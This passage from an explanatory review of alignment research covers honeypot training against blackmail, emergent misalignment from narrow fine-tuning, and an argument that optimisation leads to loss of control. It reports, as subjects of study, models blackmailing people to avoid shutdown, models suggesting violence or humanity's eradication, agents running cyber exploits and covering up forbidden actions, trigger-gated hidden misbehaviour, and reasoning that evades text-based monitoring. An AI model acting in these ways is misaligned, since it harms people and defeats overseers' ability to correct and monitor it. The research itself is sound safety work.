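The advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and it gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's conduct. Training on plain refusals of similar temptations lowered the honeypot score without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without solving it. They saw the same thing in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots. It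 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Plain refusals may have taught the model so little because the choice to refuse contributed little to the loss. The model already resisted temptation about 78% of the time, so its loss on that choice was only about 0.36 bits. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, most of which probably concerned the assistant's ordinary work. A written explanation contains many more tokens that depend on the ethical principle, so learning the principle reduces the loss more. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

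These results also don't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of better writing. Claude made the advice data by drafting each response and then rewriting it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. The rewritten answers may have contained better reasoning, but they may also have been clearer or more consistent.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

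Kutasov and colleagues also changed what the model had learned about AI in general. Before the chat training, they trained a base model on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

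This is close to a direct test of whether frequency matters. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned what to expect of AIs mostly from science fiction, much of which shows AIs behaving badly. The new text made good AI characters more common in the training data, and the model's behaviour improved in situations the text never described.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to several versions of a smaller Claude model, those trained on the documents kept their advantage. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions to ordinary chat problems that did not require tools. Honeypot scores then improved somewhat faster, probably because the training situations were more varied.

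Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, which reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt also generalised poorly and the methods they reported were the best of many variants they tried. Even with these methods, the training was incomplete, since the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

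Training against a test can also produce a fix that works more broadly. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests at once may have helped, since a narrow habit that passes one test is less likely to pass them all.

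### Narrow bad examples, broad bad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the training generalised much further than anyone intended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Betley's team asked the model about unrelated matters, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

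*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The model had apparently also learned from what the context implied about the assistant's intentions.

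In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of earlier safety training can't fully explain the effect.

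Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward gives much less information than a written example, they infer that general misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

To look for that representation, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training. One feature, associated with toxic characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehavior.

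### Is the general solution easier to learn?

The bad car advice fits at least two rules. One is to give bad advice about cars and behave normally otherwise, and the other is to give bad advice about everything. The first is narrower, but a model that follows it must also recognise when the subject is cars. If all the training examples are about cars, leaving out that condition does not increase the training loss.

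Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in a follow-up that the general solution is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the follow-up based this conclusion on measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency is typically measured by how small a change to the weights is enough to reach a given loss, and stability by how well the solution survives disturbances to the weights.

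Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps. No run produced a model that behaved meaningfully better on general questions at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the better the model fit the narrow data, the more it misbehaved elsewhere. They acknowledge that all their runs may have ended near the same solution, so a narrow one could still exist.

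Nadaf tested whether the general solution relies on something the model already has. Before any harmful training, he compared the internal activity of a model with 14 billion weights when the same answer was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. When he removed this shared component from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. When he added the shared component to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

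These results support the idea that fine-tuning strengthens an existing type of character. But removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not produce a model that was bad only in the intended way. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through post-training, so the component may have come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

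#### The effect varies widely

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct. If $r$ is the rate of misconduct before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.5. The researchers excluded test questions about the training data's subject. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. The training method may have had too little influence on Qwen's unusual architecture. On the eight questions from the original study, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on average, although it increased discrimination.

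In Nadaf's model, flawed code presented as teaching material caused at least as much misconduct as ordinary flawed code, the reverse of the original finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the apparent cure came largely from differences in answer length. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misconduct caused by insecure code, and that result is worth checking for the same problem.

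The format of the training text can also affect whether emergent misalignment occurs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that documents written by people did not reliably cause it, while artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

### Broad is not the same as deep

Emergent misalignment contradicts the claim that training always prefers the narrowest rule that fits. It is weaker evidence against the claim that training favours what is common. A careless or malicious character helps predict text about medicine, money, crime and much else, so the model probably uses it often during pretraining. Once the model has learned such a character, fine-tuning can easily reuse it.

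The malicious character is also broad but not especially deep, since a model can adopt a hostile tone or give harmful advice without a long chain of reasoning. Learning to be generally malicious is therefore much easier than learning a general procedure for proofs.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some evidence that pretraining frequency affects what models learn about how to behave. It used an artificial world in which every task had a normal version and a misaligned one, and varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. For a task that was hard to learn, how far misconduct spread after narrow training depended on how common the misaligned version had been in pretraining.

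The same account can explain why plain refusals taught Claude so little while bad advice changed other models so much. Refusing was already Claude's most likely response. A well-behaved assistant is very unlikely to give harmful advice, so training on that advice produces a much higher loss and changes the weights more. For example, if the model gave a harmful answer a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that answer would be about 10 bits.

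The data can also lead a model to learn the narrow rule. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models given common remedies for emergent misalignment passed standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained a certain trigger. A model can lower its loss on good examples by limiting its bad behaviour to certain contexts, without eliminating it.

### From an imperfect objective to loss of control

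Maier and colleagues argue in six main steps that continued optimisation leads to loss of control. The evidence on training losses supports the first three steps much better than the rest.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Trained models never fully satisfy their objective | Strong, from theory and experiments |
| Finite data leave behaviour in new situations open | Strong, from shortcuts and the results on conduct |
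| The objective never fully states the goal | Strong for next-token loss and for rewards |
| Strong optimisation then damages the goal | Proved under particular assumptions about the size of errors |
| Capable agents protect themselves and resist correction | Requires assumptions about agents |
| People eventually cannot contain them | Requires assumptions about future abilities and safeguards |

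The first step follows from the three kinds of error that separate a trained model from the best possible predictor. But the argument also requires those errors to be harmful. A model whose loss is a millionth of a bit above the lowest possible fails to satisfy its objective, yet an error that small is harmless.

The second step doesn't imply that models will behave badly in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data did just as little to determine how the model would behave as an agent, and the model behaved better.

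For the third step, Maier and colleagues point out that human preferences are vague, differ between people and are often inconsistent. A reward model, which developers train to predict human judgements, inherits these problems and adds errors of its own. For example, when Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to select the honeypot transcripts, the results were worse than with their first filter, and they concluded that the reward model was poor at recognising good conduct in such situations.

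#### When does more optimisation do harm?

The fourth step treats training as selection among possible models. Let $G$ be how well a model meets the real goal, $\widetilde{M}$ its score on the training objective and $q_\alpha$ the score that only a share $\alpha$ of models exceed. The question is what happens to

$$\mathbb{E}[\,G \mid \widetilde{M}\ge q_\alpha\,]$$

as $\alpha$ shrinks and selection becomes stricter. In the harmful case, this average falls. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it useless but gives it an enormous score. The best of 100 models will probably be a good one, because there is only a 1% chance that any of them has the flaw. The best of a million will almost certainly be useless.

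A model can't earn such an enormous score from next-token loss on fixed text, because the best it can do is imitate the text faithfully. It can play a villain or a helpful expert, but more accurate prediction doesn't by itself make the villain more likely to appear. The step is more plausible for reinforcement learning, where a model can find a way to earn a high reward without doing the task.

Chen and colleagues' result shows that optimising a measure of safety can improve behaviour beyond what it measures. It doesn't refute the fourth step, because each training run took only about 30 minutes on one processor, and harm might appear only under much stronger optimisation. Maier and colleagues rely on this uncertainty. They argue that nobody can find in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and that the conditions for a harmless outcome are unlikely to hold, but they haven't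 measured how unlikely.

#### What the argument assumes about agents

The fifth step depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would benefit from staying on, gaining resources and preventing changes to their goals. A low training loss doesn't show that a model has lasting goals of this kind. Maier and colleagues state the step as a condition of their argument and acknowledge that critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, dispute that such behaviour is inevitable.

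They also cite experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues studied the same behaviour and think the models were falling back on stories about AI where safety training had left a gap. If they are right, the blackmail is poor evidence that stronger optimisation leads agents to protect themselves. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning made the models behave better. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers reward only success at a task. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

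Lindsey reports that, outside fictional tests, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that current training fails to prevent some serious misconduct by agents. To support the fifth step, researchers would also need evidence that the agents acted to preserve themselves or their goals, and that such behaviour becomes more common as optimisation gets stronger.

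The sixth step is a forecast about whether AI abilities will outgrow human safeguards, and training losses provide little evidence about that. The outcome depends partly on whether people can still tell what models are doing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading its text.

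Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting model size. Their own argument makes such a limit hard to set, because nobody can locate the breaking point that developers would need to stay safely below. A general limit would also restrict useful training. Kutasov and colleagues improved their models' conduct by training them further on different data, and a limit based only on the amount of optimisation would treat that training the same as training that rewards cheating.
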